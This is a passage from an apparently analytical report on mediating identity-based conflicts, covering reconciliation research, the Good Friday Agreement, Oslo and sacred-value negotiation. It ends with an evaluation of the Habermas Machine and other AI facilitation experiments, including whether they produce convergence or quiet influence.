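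The trial suggests that reconciliation need not flatten moral disagreement, since villagers could forgive someone and rebuild ties with him without revising their moral judgement. *Can the Wounds of War be Healed?* (Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi, 2015), an earlier version of the study, found no significant change in how far people held former fighters responsible for their actions. Villagers also thought a return to fighting was as likely as before. The war had no overt ethnic or religious dimension, however, so it is uncertain whether such ceremonies would work between two peoples who each deny the other's right to the land.

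### How common ground can weaken a case for change

In Sierra Leone the grievance was the main subject of the meeting. Many contact programmes avoid grievances and concentrate on what the groups share. Saguy, Tausch and colleagues tested the effects of this approach in *The Irony of Harmony* (2009). They assigned people to groups with more or less power and had them discuss either what the groups had in common or how they differed. Members of the weaker groups expected fairer treatment after talking about what they had in common, but the stronger groups treated them less fairly than they expected.

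A well-intentioned mediator could produce the same result in Quebec. Suppose an AI system brings together Muslim teachers who want to wear headscarves and colleagues who support the ban. It has been told to find common ground, so it asks why they chose teaching and what they want for their pupils. The Muslim teachers come away thinking their colleagues are fair-minded and will speak up for them, so they campaign less against the law. Their colleagues have heard no complaint and feel no pressure, so they do nothing, and the ban stays in force even though both groups report warmer feelings.

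The disagreement in this example looks smaller, although nobody has lied or conceded anything, because the instruction to talk about common ground disadvantaged one side much more than the other. Supporters of the ban already have the law they want and lose nothing by discussing something else, whereas the Muslim teachers lose the chance to discuss what they came to discuss. *Cross-group friendship and collective action in community solidarity initiatives with displaced people* summarises research which found that advantaged groups prefer not to discuss differences in power, while disadvantaged groups want to share their experiences of inequality. A system that chooses topics both sides like will therefore tend to favour the stronger side's agenda. Giving each group equal influence over a joint text doesn't solve this, because the stronger group can usually accept having no text.

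Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In a survey by Saguy and colleagues, Arab citizens of Israel who had more positive contact with Jews saw them as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer supported social change less. In *A Darker Side of Hope*, Hasan-Aslih, Pliskin and colleagues distinguish hope for harmony with the other group from hope for equality, and find that hope for harmony makes disadvantaged people less inclined to take collective action. Drawing on work on meetings between Jews and Arabs in Israel, Maoz (2012) argues that encounters aimed at reconciliation can hold back political change.

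The largest test suggests that in everyday life the effect is slight. *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact* combines 98 studies of 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. Those with more contact perceived slightly less injustice (a correlation of −0.07), took part in less collective action (−0.06) and were less supportive of policies to repair past wrongs (−0.07). A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation between people, and the results varied considerably between studies. The correlations may arise because people who have more pleasant contact have fewer of the unpleasant encounters that drive people to protest, rather than because friendship calms them. When the analysis accounted for negative contact, the link with positive contact disappeared.

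These averages are only partly reassuring about AI mediators. Everyday contact includes arguments, slights and conversations about politics, but an AI mediator can keep every exchange on safe subjects, which makes it more like the laboratory experiment, where the researchers set the topic. People who campaign less after a good meeting are not always making a mistake, since the other side may really have become fairer. A mediator could check this by asking the weaker group what it now expects the stronger group to do, and then asking the stronger group whether it will do it.

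### Whether grievances need a common identity first

Defenders of common ground can reply that people rarely listen to a complaint from someone they regard as an outsider. When the Quebec teacher says the law treats her unfairly, she appeals to what citizens owe one another. A colleague who doesn't think of her as a fellow Quebecer may feel he owes her no answer. On this view, a mediator has to establish some shared identity before either side can raise a grievance with any hope of success.

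Reimer, Becker and colleagues note in *Intergroup contact and social change* that positive contact can discourage disadvantaged people from acting for their own group, but can also encourage advantaged people to act on that group's behalf. Research on cross-group friendship suggests that both groups are more willing to meet when they can form a shared identity, and that they want the meeting to acknowledge their differences. This supports combining shared identity with acknowledgment of differences, but doesn't show that shared identity has to come first.

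A shared identity is also not enough on its own to reduce prejudice. Lebanese and Syrians share a language, much of their culture and, for the most part, a religion, but Mousa and colleagues observe that this has done little to reduce Lebanese prejudice against Syrians. The chatbot that presented Latin American immigrants as both Latin American and American was meant to convey both common ground and difference.

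What the stronger side says about the inequality may matter more than the order of topics. Shum and colleagues (2025) review experiments in which a friendly member of the advantaged group openly condemned the inequality between the groups. Contact then no longer made disadvantaged people less willing to act against it, and in some studies it made them more willing, so people can warm to the other group and still hold a grievance. In a real conflict, though, many people on the stronger side don't think the inequality is unjust, and a mediator can't condemn it on their behalf.

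### When the listener is a machine

A program could copy much of what the listeners did in Bruneau and Saxe's experiments. The listeners followed instructions, typed their replies and didn't share their opinions, and in Arizona a translation program carried the messages between English and Spanish. Palestinians' attitudes improved more when they thought the listener had summarised them well (a correlation of 0.45). How likeable or empathetic the listener seemed made no detectable difference. LLMs can be good at summarising accurately, provided they don't leave out the uncomfortable parts.

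But participants believed, correctly, that the person reading their words belonged to the other side. Palestinians who wrote without a partner wrote at least as much as those with one, but their attitudes didn't improve. They had neither a summary nor an Israeli reader, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. Bruneau and Saxe proposed testing a partner from a group outside the conflict. Researchers could give everyone the same summary and vary whether it comes from a program, an outsider, an opponent, or an opponent helped by a program. They would need to measure attitudes again weeks later, because the original effect disappeared within a week.

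Meeting online probably doesn't in itself make contact less effective. In Lowe's review, online contact had effects 0.25 standard deviations larger than in-person contact, although only seven of the 41 experiments were online, and they may have differed in other ways. Participants in those seven experiments also had contact with other people rather than an AI.

It may be easier for a program to inform the stronger side than to act as a listener for the weaker one. Two results did not depend on a live exchange with the other group. Israelis who only read a Palestinian's account and wrote their own improved by 3.4 points, not significantly less than those who had a partner, and the empathy lessons in Lebanon reduced prejudice even without mixed classes. For the weaker side, it is safer to use AI to help a real opponent listen. For instance, the AI could ask the speaker to check the opponent's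 summary and send it back if it leaves something out.

Software also can't replace a teammate in Iraq or a perpetrator asking for forgiveness in Sierra Leone. But it could easily reproduce the painful part of the ceremonies by inviting thousands of people to describe the worst thing that ever happened to them. In Sierra Leone, mental health suffered even though Fambul Tok had trained local committees in trauma healing and kept in touch with the villages afterwards. A chatbot that collects such testimony from people alone at home could cause similar harm without rebuilding ties between neighbours.

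## Peace agreements that left the moral question open

Enemies have sometimes stopped fighting without agreeing who was right. In Northern Ireland, unionists, who are mostly Protestant, want to stay in the United Kingdom, while nationalists, who are mostly Catholic, want a united Ireland. Three decades of violence killed more than 3,700 people and injured more than 47,500 (Hayward, 2023, *It's time to fix the Good Friday/Belfast Agreement*). On 10 April 1998, the British and Irish governments and several Northern Irish parties reached the Good Friday Agreement, which ended most of the fighting. Unionists and nationalists still disagree about which country Northern Ireland should belong to.

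### Clauses that protected both aspirations

In *The Northern Ireland Peace Agreement* (1998), the parties call their competing aspirations "equally legitimate". This is one of the kinds of meta-consensus that Dryzek and Niemeyer describe. A nationalist could accept that wanting to be British was legitimate and keep working for a united Ireland.

The consent clauses set out how people will choose between the two aspirations. Northern Ireland stays in the United Kingdom unless a majority of its people vote to leave. Unification also needs the consent of the Republic of Ireland, and if both parts of the island consent, the two governments must pass the necessary laws. The British minister for Northern Ireland must call a referendum if a majority for unification seems likely, and must then wait at least seven years before calling another.

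In *Ambiguity, Sovereignty, and Identity in Ireland*, Friedberg (2005) calls two of these clauses the Agreement's "foundational ambiguity". One recognises whatever choice a majority in Northern Ireland makes, and the other recognises the right of the people of the whole island to self-determination. Nationalists could celebrate Britain's recognition of a single Irish nation and expect the growing Catholic population to end the unionist majority, while unionists could celebrate their veto and expect to keep it.

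But a unionist and a nationalist would agree about what happens if 51 per cent vote to leave, even though they would disagree about why the vote counts. The unionist would say that the people of Northern Ireland are entitled to decide their own future. The nationalist would say that the Irish nation is exercising a right that partition denied it in the 1920s. The clauses therefore specify what people must do but leave the justification open, whereas "schools should respect everyone's convictions" doesn't specify what anyone must do. The exception is the trigger for a referendum, since the text doesn't specify what evidence should convince the minister that a majority is likely.

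Ireland also changed its constitution, which had claimed the whole island since 1937. The new articles replace that legal claim with an aspiration, the nation's "firm will" to unite the island's people, but only peacefully and with majority consent in both parts. PoliticsHome (2024) explains that this change helped pro-Agreement unionists accept a council of ministers from north and south, which nationalists could see as the beginning of all-Ireland institutions.

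Another clause gives everyone in Northern Ireland the right to identify as Irish, British or both, and to hold both citizenships. These rights would still apply if sovereignty changed. The territory can belong to only one state at a time, but people on the losing side of a referendum would keep their nationality. Mediators in other conflicts could look for parts of an identity that the parties can guarantee whatever they decide about the main issue.

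### Sharing power between two blocs

Members of the new Northern Ireland Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. The most important decisions require support from both blocs, which the Assembly can show in either of two ways:

- a majority of everyone voting, including a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists
- 60 per cent of everyone voting, including at least 40 per cent of unionists and 40 per cent of nationalists

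Any 30 of the original 108 members could demand such a vote on other matters. Suppose an Assembly has 55 unionists, 43 nationalists and 10 others, and everyone votes. A bill backed by all 55 unionists and all 10 others gets 65 votes, just over 60 per cent, but it fails unless at least 18 nationalists also support it.

The rule resembles max-min agreement, except that the Assembly can reject every option. It disadvantages people who belong to neither bloc, because the votes of members who register as "other" count towards the overall total but not towards either of the separate tests.

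A veto that protects each side also lets either side stop the government from working. The fact-checking service FactCheckNI calculated that the power-sharing government did not function for 890 days (48.7 per cent) of its first five years and 1,071 days (58.7 per cent) of the five years to November 2022, as The Irish News' *Formation of the Northern Ireland Assembly* (2023) reports. The Agreement's wording doesn't explain all of this, since the government ran without interruption for a decade before it collapsed in 2017 over a scandal about subsidies for renewable heating, according to The Irish News' *Northern Ireland could return to direct rule from Westminster* (2017).

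### Promises that each side waited for the other to keep

The early crises had more to do with the Agreement's promises about weapons and soldiers. The table compares those promises with two that had clearer deadlines.

| Promise | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Release prisoners from armed groups that kept a ceasefire | Two years after the release scheme began | The governments released them by 2000 |
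| Set up a commission on police reform | Report by summer 1999 | The commission reported that September, but its proposals met resistance |
| Return British forces to peacetime levels | As early as possible, given the level of threat | Britain offered an overall plan only in December 2000 |
| Disarm armed groups | Two years after the referendums, "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement" | The Irish Republican Army (IRA) first gave up weapons in October 2001 and finished in 2005 |

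The IRA, the main armed group fighting British rule, did not sign the Agreement. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, promised with the other parties to use "any influence they may have" to achieve disarmament. The Agreement did not make disarmament a condition for Sinn Féin to enter government. But David Trimble, leader of the largest unionist party, took a private letter from the British prime minister, Tony Blair, to mean that the IRA must disarm first. Sinn Féin expected the IRA to disarm while Britain withdrew soldiers and reformed the police.

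Power-sharing began in December 1999, and Britain suspended it the following February because the IRA had not started to disarm. It resumed in May, after the IRA promised to put its weapons "completely and verifiably" beyond use. In July 2001 Trimble resigned as First Minister over the same issue.

Leahy (2025), in *The Rocky Road to Decommissioning*, blames the delay in the IRA's disarmament mainly on Britain and the unionists. Republicans, the nationalists allied with the IRA, struggled to persuade their supporters that the war was over while army watchtowers were still standing. Army commanders refused to remove the towers while armed groups remained a threat, and Britain's plan of December 2000 required the IRA to disarm first. In the summer of 2001, the British and Irish governments named particular bases and towers that Britain would demolish, and within days the IRA proposed a method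 of disarming.

Other historians think the IRA kept its weapons to extract more concessions, and disarmed only because the attacks of 11 September 2001 turned the United States against armed groups. The IRA made its proposal a month before those attacks, which supports Leahy. But it withdrew the proposal a week after making it and gave up no weapons until October, so the attacks may have mattered more than he thinks.

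By January 2004 Blair was saying that ambiguity, once "a necessary friend" to the peace process, had become its enemy. Friedberg's distinction is more useful. He thinks people can keep incompatible beliefs about history and nationhood, but must be clear about what they have promised to do. The table partly supports this. The prisoners' clause was precise, and the governments kept it. But they had the power to release prisoners, whereas disarmament depended on each side trusting the other.

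Stricter wording might also have prevented any agreement. Blair's predecessor, John Major, had demanded that the IRA start disarming before Sinn Féin could join the talks. Republicans considered themselves undefeated and saw this as a demand to surrender. The IRA ended its ceasefire in February 1996 by bombing London's Docklands. Blair dropped the demand, the IRA called another ceasefire in July 1997, and the parties reached agreement nine months later.

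Diplomats call such deliberately open wording "constructive ambiguity". A columnist in The Royal Gazette judges that the fall in violence vindicated it, because the ambiguity gave both sides time to believe they could pursue their aims through politics. Mitchell (2009) is more critical, concluding in *Cooking the Fudge* that it helped political progress but not relations between the two communities. A mediator who needs a vague promise to get a deal could at least have the parties set a date for making the promise precise.

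### Oslo and the order of issues

In the Oslo process, which began in 1993, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization recognised each other and agreed on a five-year period of limited Palestinian self-government in parts of the West Bank and Gaza. They left Jerusalem, refugees, Israeli settlements and borders for later talks, which ended without agreement at Camp David in July 2000. A Palestinian uprising began that autumn.

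The Good Friday Agreement also postponed the largest question, but it set out how people would decide it and what would happen until they did. At Oslo, the parties agreed to negotiate about Jerusalem and the refugees but did not agree on what would happen if those negotiations failed. Meanwhile, both sides lost trust. Atran and Axelrod point out that Israel kept building settlements, which Palestinians saw as inconsistent with recognizing their rights, and that the Palestinian Authority failed to prevent armed attacks on Israeli civilians.

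The negotiators at Oslo could not simply have copied the Irish solution, because a referendum on Jerusalem would first need an agreement about who may vote. Irish republicans raised the same difficulty. They wanted one vote for the whole island, and accepting separate votes in the north and south was a major concession.

Atran and Axelrod argue that leaving sacred issues for last blocks compromise even on material matters. They think sacred values determine which deals people will consider, and they cite the backfire experiments in support. If they are right, negotiators who start with money and infrastructure may make the sacred issues harder to settle.

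The talks at Taba, Egypt, in January 2001 offer some support. The Palestinian delegation formally insisted that Israel accept moral and legal responsibility for displacing the refugees in 1948. But its negotiators played down this demand once Israel was willing to express some responsibility for Palestinian suffering and to let a limited number of refugees return. The talks ended without a deal as Bill Clinton was leaving office and the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, was about to lose power. Atran and Axelrod ask in a footnote whether Barak's readiness to apologise had reduced his support.

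Taking easier issues first can produce early agreements that build trust and give leaders something to show their supporters. Starting with the hardest issue can prevent talks from starting at all, as Major's demand nearly did. Advocates of taking easier issues first could add that what people regard as sacred may change over time. Ariel Merari, formerly Israel's chief hostage negotiator, told Atran and Axelrod that most Israelis stopped seeing rule over the West Bank as a matter of survival after the Palestinian leadership recognised Israel.

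These positions conflict less than they seem to, because people can recognise a sacred claim without deciding it. The parties in Northern Ireland recognised both national aspirations in 1998 and left the choice between them to future voters. A mediator could similarly ask the parties to acknowledge early on what Jerusalem means to each of them, without first asking who should govern it.

Two cases can't establish that this order works better. Northern Ireland and the Middle East differed in many other ways, including the balance of military power and the assassination of Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995. Researchers also tend to choose famous agreements whose outcomes they already know, so they can judge the same vague clause constructive if peace held and careless if it didn't. The Good Friday Agreement shows that people can end a long conflict while keeping incompatible national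 aims, but a mediator can't use it to estimate how often similar terms would succeed.

### Five ways to reframe a sacred value

Atran and Axelrod think negotiators can often change how people apply a sacred value without asking them to give it up, and they support this with historical examples.

A government can show respect by giving its opponent something that matters little to itself but a great deal to the opponent. In 1971 an American table tennis team visited China and lost match after match. Americans hardly cared about the sport, but it carried national prestige in China, and the visit helped the two countries begin repairing relations. Atran and Axelrod doubt that cricket could do the same for India and Pakistan, because both countries care about winning.

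An apology can make it possible to discuss material terms. In the early 1950s Israel badly needed money but refused to discuss German compensation until Germany publicly expressed contrition for the murder of Europe's Jews. On 27 September 1951, in a speech whose wording the two sides had negotiated, the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, acknowledged the "immeasurable suffering" of the Jews. He also claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes and taken no part. Atran and Axelrod consider his contrition only half-hearted, but it was enough to start reconciliation. In 2004 the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, apologised for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq but blamed a few individuals, and many people in the Arab and Muslim world angrily rejected his apology.

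Negotiators can also use the ambiguity of a value. The United States government had promised Americans that it would accept only Japan's "unconditional surrender", while the Japanese insisted on preserving their emperor. The Americans kept the phrase but let the emperor retain his title and liberty. This removed an obstacle to surrender, but the wording alone can't explain why the war ended, because Japan had also suffered two atomic bombings and a Soviet invasion of Manchuria.

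One way to shift the context of a value is to postpone its fulfilment indefinitely. In the 1920s Joseph Stalin put communism in the Soviet Union ahead of world revolution without abandoning the larger goal. Atran and Axelrod compare this with proposals by Hamas for a *hudna*, a renewable truce with Israel that would not involve recognising it. Such postponement can make a truce acceptable to one side while frightening the other, as when many Israelis feared that Hamas would use a truce to prepare for another attack.

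Finally, leaders can rank their values provisionally. David Ben-Gurion accepted a partition plan that gave the future state of Israel no control over Jerusalem, because he put statehood first. Abraham Lincoln was willing to postpone emancipation to save the Union. That delay would have kept people enslaved longer without giving them any say in the decision, a danger that Atran and Axelrod do not discuss. A mediator should ask who would be harmed by waiting, because a provisional ranking can become the kind of rotten compromise that Margalit condemns.

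Atran and Axelrod chose these cases to illustrate their methods and did not count how often each method failed, so the cases are more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence that any method will work. An AI mediator could suggest several reframings to a party in private, but it should not decide for a religious community what its sacred value requires.

### What leaders said about recognition

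In February 2007, Atran, Axelrod and Davis presented similar deals to leaders on both sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict (*Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, 2007). Fourteen leaders, in Syria, Israel and the Palestinian territories, confirmed statements for publication. The leaders reacted much as absolutists in the surveys had, but they saw a symbolic concession as a condition for serious negotiations rather than as enough for a deal.

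Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace deal without a right of return. He refused more emphatically when interviewers added American aid for rebuilding to the offer, saying "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He said an apology would matter, but only as a beginning, because Palestinians had lost houses and land and "something has to be done about that".

Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, said he would seriously consider two states based on the 1967 borders if all the main Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state in the region. He said Palestinians would also have to change their textbooks, and Israel would need border adjustments to put its main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

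Leaders risk little by saying such things in an interview. The researchers report that nothing interviewees said off the record contradicted the published statements, but it is unclear how these leaders would have responded to a real offer. Netanyahu later returned to power and came to oppose a Palestinian state. The interviews do suggest that a mediator who secures an apology should be ready to discuss houses, borders and security immediately afterwards.

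### Peace as a continuing political struggle

Some researchers think a good settlement includes continued disagreement. They call this agonistic peace, building on Mouffe's idea that enemies can become adversaries. In this view, a peace agreement succeeds if people can keep pursuing incompatible goals by political means. In *Towards agonistic peacebuilding*, Aggestam, Cristiano and Strömbom apply the idea to the Middle East and examine what conditions allow a conflict to change in this way.

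In *Negotiating Inclusion in Transitions from Conflict*, Bell and Pospisil describe a related outcome, a "formalised political unsettlement", in which the parties build the disagreement at the heart of the conflict into political institutions instead of resolving it. Northern Ireland's Assembly fits this description well because its members register the identities they disagree over and then govern together. Ambiguity about territory can also make daily life easier. Conciliation Resources' *Peacebuilding and principled pragmatism* describes how blurred borders and flexible citizenship in Moldova have let people move to and from the breakaway region of Transnistria.

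One objection is that such institutions may keep the conflict going. PeaceRep's *Peace and Political Unsettlement* accepts that power-sharing can stop violence while prolonging the contest between the sides. In Northern Ireland's 2003 election, voters moved from the moderate parties that had led the compromise to the more hardline party on each side. A defender of agonistic peace can answer that competing for votes is far better than war, and that the two hardline parties later governed together. But a country still has to run hospitals and pass budgets, so a settlement that preserves the disagreement should include a way to make ordinary decisions when the parties fall out.

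The evidence for agonistic peace is still thin. Strömbom and Bramsen observed in *Agonistic peace* (2022) that researchers had developed the idea mainly as a theory. With Anne Lene Stein, they have since devised indicators of agonism and applied them to the Oslo, Good Friday and Colombian agreements. *The Oslo Accords and Agonistic Peace*, a summary from CMES, a research centre at Lund University, lists the dilemmas they found. One comes from the common rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The rule lets negotiators explore concessions without being bound by them, but it may also tempt them to word the last disagreements ambiguously so that they can sign the whole package.

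### Deals based on interests

In 2025 and 2026 the debate about peacemaking turned to transactional deals, in which the parties and outside powers trade things they want and make little attempt to address the causes of the war. *Transactional peacemaking* (Hellmüller and Salaymeh, 2025) links the trend to states that arm one side in a war and also act as peacemakers. The United States brokered six major agreements in 2025, and Day observed in *The New Art of the Peace Deal* that many already seemed to be failing.

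The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda signed one such agreement in Washington in December 2025. It came with economic deals that gave the United States extensive access to Congolese minerals. Karapetyan and Eickhoff, in *Transactional deal-making* (September 2026), report that supporters see such bargains as a pragmatic and more honest way to reach short-term deals where everything else has failed. Critics reply that these bargains enrich political and business elites and leave the causes of conflict in place.

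Karapetyan and Eickhoff worry more about the purpose of bargaining than about bargaining itself. They think a transactional deal could in principle start a broader peace process, but they see little sign that recent deals are doing so. They also fear that outside powers will use peace talks to pursue their own material interests. A mediator who gains mining rights from a settlement also fails the United Nations' test of impartiality.

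Pragmatists make a strong case for including violent actors in peace talks. Amani Africa's *Negotiating War and Rethinking Mediation in Africa* argues that wars end when these actors enter a political process, however reluctantly, and not when others isolate them morally. Sinn Féin's entry into the Northern Irish talks is a good example. But Kurtz (2026), in *Peace in Crisis*, finds that agreements have too often entrenched violent actors. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Beyond Ceasefires* warns about the secret pact that the leaders of Ethiopia and Eritrea made in 2018, which bypassed Ethiopia's institutions and led to other wars.

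A transactional deal can leave the moral question open, as the Good Friday Agreement did. But the Northern Irish parties also agreed on a lawful way to pursue that question, and voters on both sides of the border approved the terms. An exchange of minerals for security gives people with a grievance no such way to pursue it, and the deal may last only as long as the outside power wants the minerals.

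Two governments can trade minerals without asking anyone to give up something sacred, so the backfire experiments don't count against every commercial deal. The risk of backfire is greater when a mediator presents investment as a reason to abandon a claim to a homeland.

Publicity creates another problem. CMI (2026), a Finnish peace organisation, describes how heads of state now mediate in public and use the exposure to pressure opponents. This may hurry a leader into signing a ceasefire, but it is a poor way to obtain an apology, which Atran and Axelrod advise negotiators to try out privately before making it public.

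## Experiments in which AI writes a group's joint statement

The Habermas Machine, an AI system, writes a joint statement for a small group within seconds, whereas Northern Ireland's negotiators spent months on a text that unionists and nationalists could both sign. In the experiments that introduced it, participants slightly preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their positions moved closer together. This may have happened because they came to understand the issue better, or because the procedure pushed them to conform.

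### How the machine produces a statement

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most took part online in groups of up to five and considered three questions in about an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants never exchanged messages, and they knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements.

Each question took about 15 minutes:

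1. Everyone spends five minutes writing a private opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. The machine uses these opinions to write several group statements.
3. Participants rate and rank the statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner.
4. Everyone writes a private critique of the winner.
5. The machine writes revised statements that take account of the critiques, and participants rate and rank these too.
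6. Participants choose between the original winner and the revised one, and answer a short survey.

They also rate their own position on each question before the session and again at the end.

The machine simulates an election to choose each statement it shows participants. One LLM writes 16 drafts, and a smaller model predicts how each person would rank them, based on that person's opinion and any critique. The machine then combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method to pick the winner. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues report that this simulated election contributed more to people's endorsement than any other part of the system.

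The developers trained the larger model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the smaller one on those participants' rankings. This training let the smaller model predict rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger Google model that was given only written instructions.

*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session on compulsory voting in which the researchers compared several versions of the system. The winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but mostly opposed it. It also proposed that the government encourage turnout without coercion, which nobody in the group had suggested. The revised statements changed only minor details. Four of the five participants ended up against fining people who don't vote. The fifth had stopped contributing by the revision stage and still disagreed at the end.

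Five strangers can reasonably end a discussion about voting at that point, but in an identity-based conflict, the person who stops contributing may be the one whose agreement matters most.

### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators received training but were not professionals, and they could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay if the group preferred their statements. Participants saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly when the researchers controlled for length.

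Amateurs with a few minutes to write therefore won 44 per cent of the time. The comparison also left out the critiques, so neither the AI nor the human writers could revise a statement in response to objections. It tested the ability to write an agreeable statement, which is a small part of a professional mediator's work.

The critiques proved useful. The 1,692 participants in the three main cohorts chose the revised statement over the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time, but they might have preferred it simply because they had worked on it. The researchers therefore had another 245 people write critiques and then rank some statements that used the critiques and others that did not. The statements that used them ranked higher, which is good evidence that the machine responds to objections.

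### How far positions converged

Tessler and colleagues measured stance convergence as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, a four-to-one split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

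A rise of eight points is modest. One person crossing from the minority to the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise amounts to about one such crossing for every five groups. The score also ignores how strongly people feel, so a move from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" counts as a full crossing, while a move from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree" doesn't count. Much of the convergence could have come from people who were already near the middle.

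Reading other people's opinions did not have this effect. Another 372 participants wrote opinions and then rated each other's, without any group statement, and their average score stayed the same. Writing an opinion, seeing what others thought and answering the same question twice therefore do not alone explain the convergence in the main cohorts. But the comparison does not show which part of the procedure caused it, because the comparison group wrote no critiques, read no synthesis of the arguments and never saw a statement meant to represent them all.

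In the experiment with human mediators, nobody wrote critiques, and positions converged to a similar extent in the rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's. This suggests that positions can converge without an AI author or a round of critiques. The evidence is weak, however, because the analysis was exploratory and the participants in those rounds had also read a statement by the machine.

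The researchers then repeated the procedure with a sample of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Agreement within groups rose again. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could also check whether opinion across the whole sample moved in one direction.

| Proposition | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
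| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three issues. Opinion did not change on Brexit, the issue in the set most closely tied to political identity.

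### Who moved towards whom

Group members disagreed at the start of 803 of the 1,047 rounds in the main cohorts. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. This drift towards the majority is probably real, even though the difference looks small, because random changes of mind would favour the minority. In a group split four to one, for example, four people could leave the majority and only one could join it.

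The AI's statements reflected the minority's opinions as well as the majority's. The researchers used software that represents texts as points in space to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to a statement's position. Minorities made up 29 per cent of these groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after the critiques. If the majority's average opinion is at 1 on the line and the minority's is at 0, the first statement would be at 0.71 and the revised one at 0.64, which is still closer to the majority.

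A statement could reach 0.64 by setting out both positions, with more space for the larger one, or by blending them into a mild preference that nobody had expressed, so a weight of 0.36 doesn't show that the minority's objection survived. To find out, someone has to read the statement or ask the people who objected. The measure is also rough, since an opinion's place on the line explained only about 41 per cent of the variation in how people rated their own positions.

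Tessler and colleagues also checked whether people moved towards the majority because they had read more statements supporting it. They found no such relationship, and concluded that the content of the statements mattered more than repetition. The results on asylum and national pride also count against the idea that people simply joined the majority, since both positions began with minority support in the sample and ended with majority support.

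### Whether the convergence is pressure

Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1 per cent of rounds, had not changed in 60.3 per cent, and had moved in some other direction in 4.6 per cent. According to the 2026 follow-up, they reported almost never feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view.

However, in 66.6 per cent of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. They chose their own opinion in only a third of rounds, so in at least 27 per cent of rounds people must have reported no change and still chose the group's text. One possible reason is harmless, since a polished statement can express an unchanged view better than a paragraph written in five minutes. But some people may have taken on a milder position without noticing.

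People can miss an AI system's influence on them. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide real money between charities. In the larger of the paper's two studies, some groups had an LLM facilitator and others did not. The facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they found the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. They also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitators had steered the result.

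The study shows that feeling unpressured is weak evidence of not having been influenced. But its facilitators joined a live chat, so it doesn't show that the Habermas Machine steers anyone. There are four other possible explanations for the convergence, and more than one could be true.

People may have converged because they learned something. A supporter of compulsory voting could read a statement that organises the arguments, notice a drawback she had overlooked, and change her mind, which would be unobjectionable. But people who read each other's raw opinions had access to much the same arguments and did not converge. Learning can explain the results only if a synthesis is much easier to learn from than several separate paragraphs, which is plausible but untested.

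Skilful wording may have persuaded participants beyond what the arguments justified, since the machine selects drafts for their predicted popularity. Participants also converged when a human-written statement won, but that doesn't rule this out, because people can write persuasively too. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) reports an experiment in Hebrew with 200 participants, whose opinions on controversial policies changed by similar amounts whether they talked with an LLM or a person.

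Conformity is another possibility. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed 6,232 remarks from small-group discussions between people. Where the remarks were one point more supportive of a proposal on a scale from 0 to 2, average opinion shifted 1.60 points towards it on a scale from 0 to 10. People who had said nothing shifted by 1.19 points on average. They may have wanted to agree with the group, or may have found the arguments convincing.

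The Habermas Machine removes some of the usual reasons to conform, since people write and vote in private and never meet. Participants who read only each other's opinions could also see which side had more support, but their views did not shift. If participants did conform, it was probably because they read a text presented as the group's own view.

Finally, participants may have wanted to please the researchers. People paid to spend an hour improving joint statements can guess that the study is about agreement, and may report slightly more agreement at the end. Those who only rated opinions had less reason to guess this. The Brexit result counts against a general wish to please, because such a wish should have affected answers on Brexit too. But people may be more willing to adjust their answers on the minimum wage than on Brexit. The Brexit result is also an average across the sample, so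 movement towards Leave in some groups could have cancelled out movement towards Remain in others.

The evidence makes heavy-handed pressure unlikely, but it doesn't settle how much of the change in people's views came from careful thought. The Brexit result, which covers only one question in one sample, suggests that people keep the positions that matter most to them. For identity-based conflicts, this eases the worry about pressure but also makes convergence seem less likely.

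### A control that would separate the explanations

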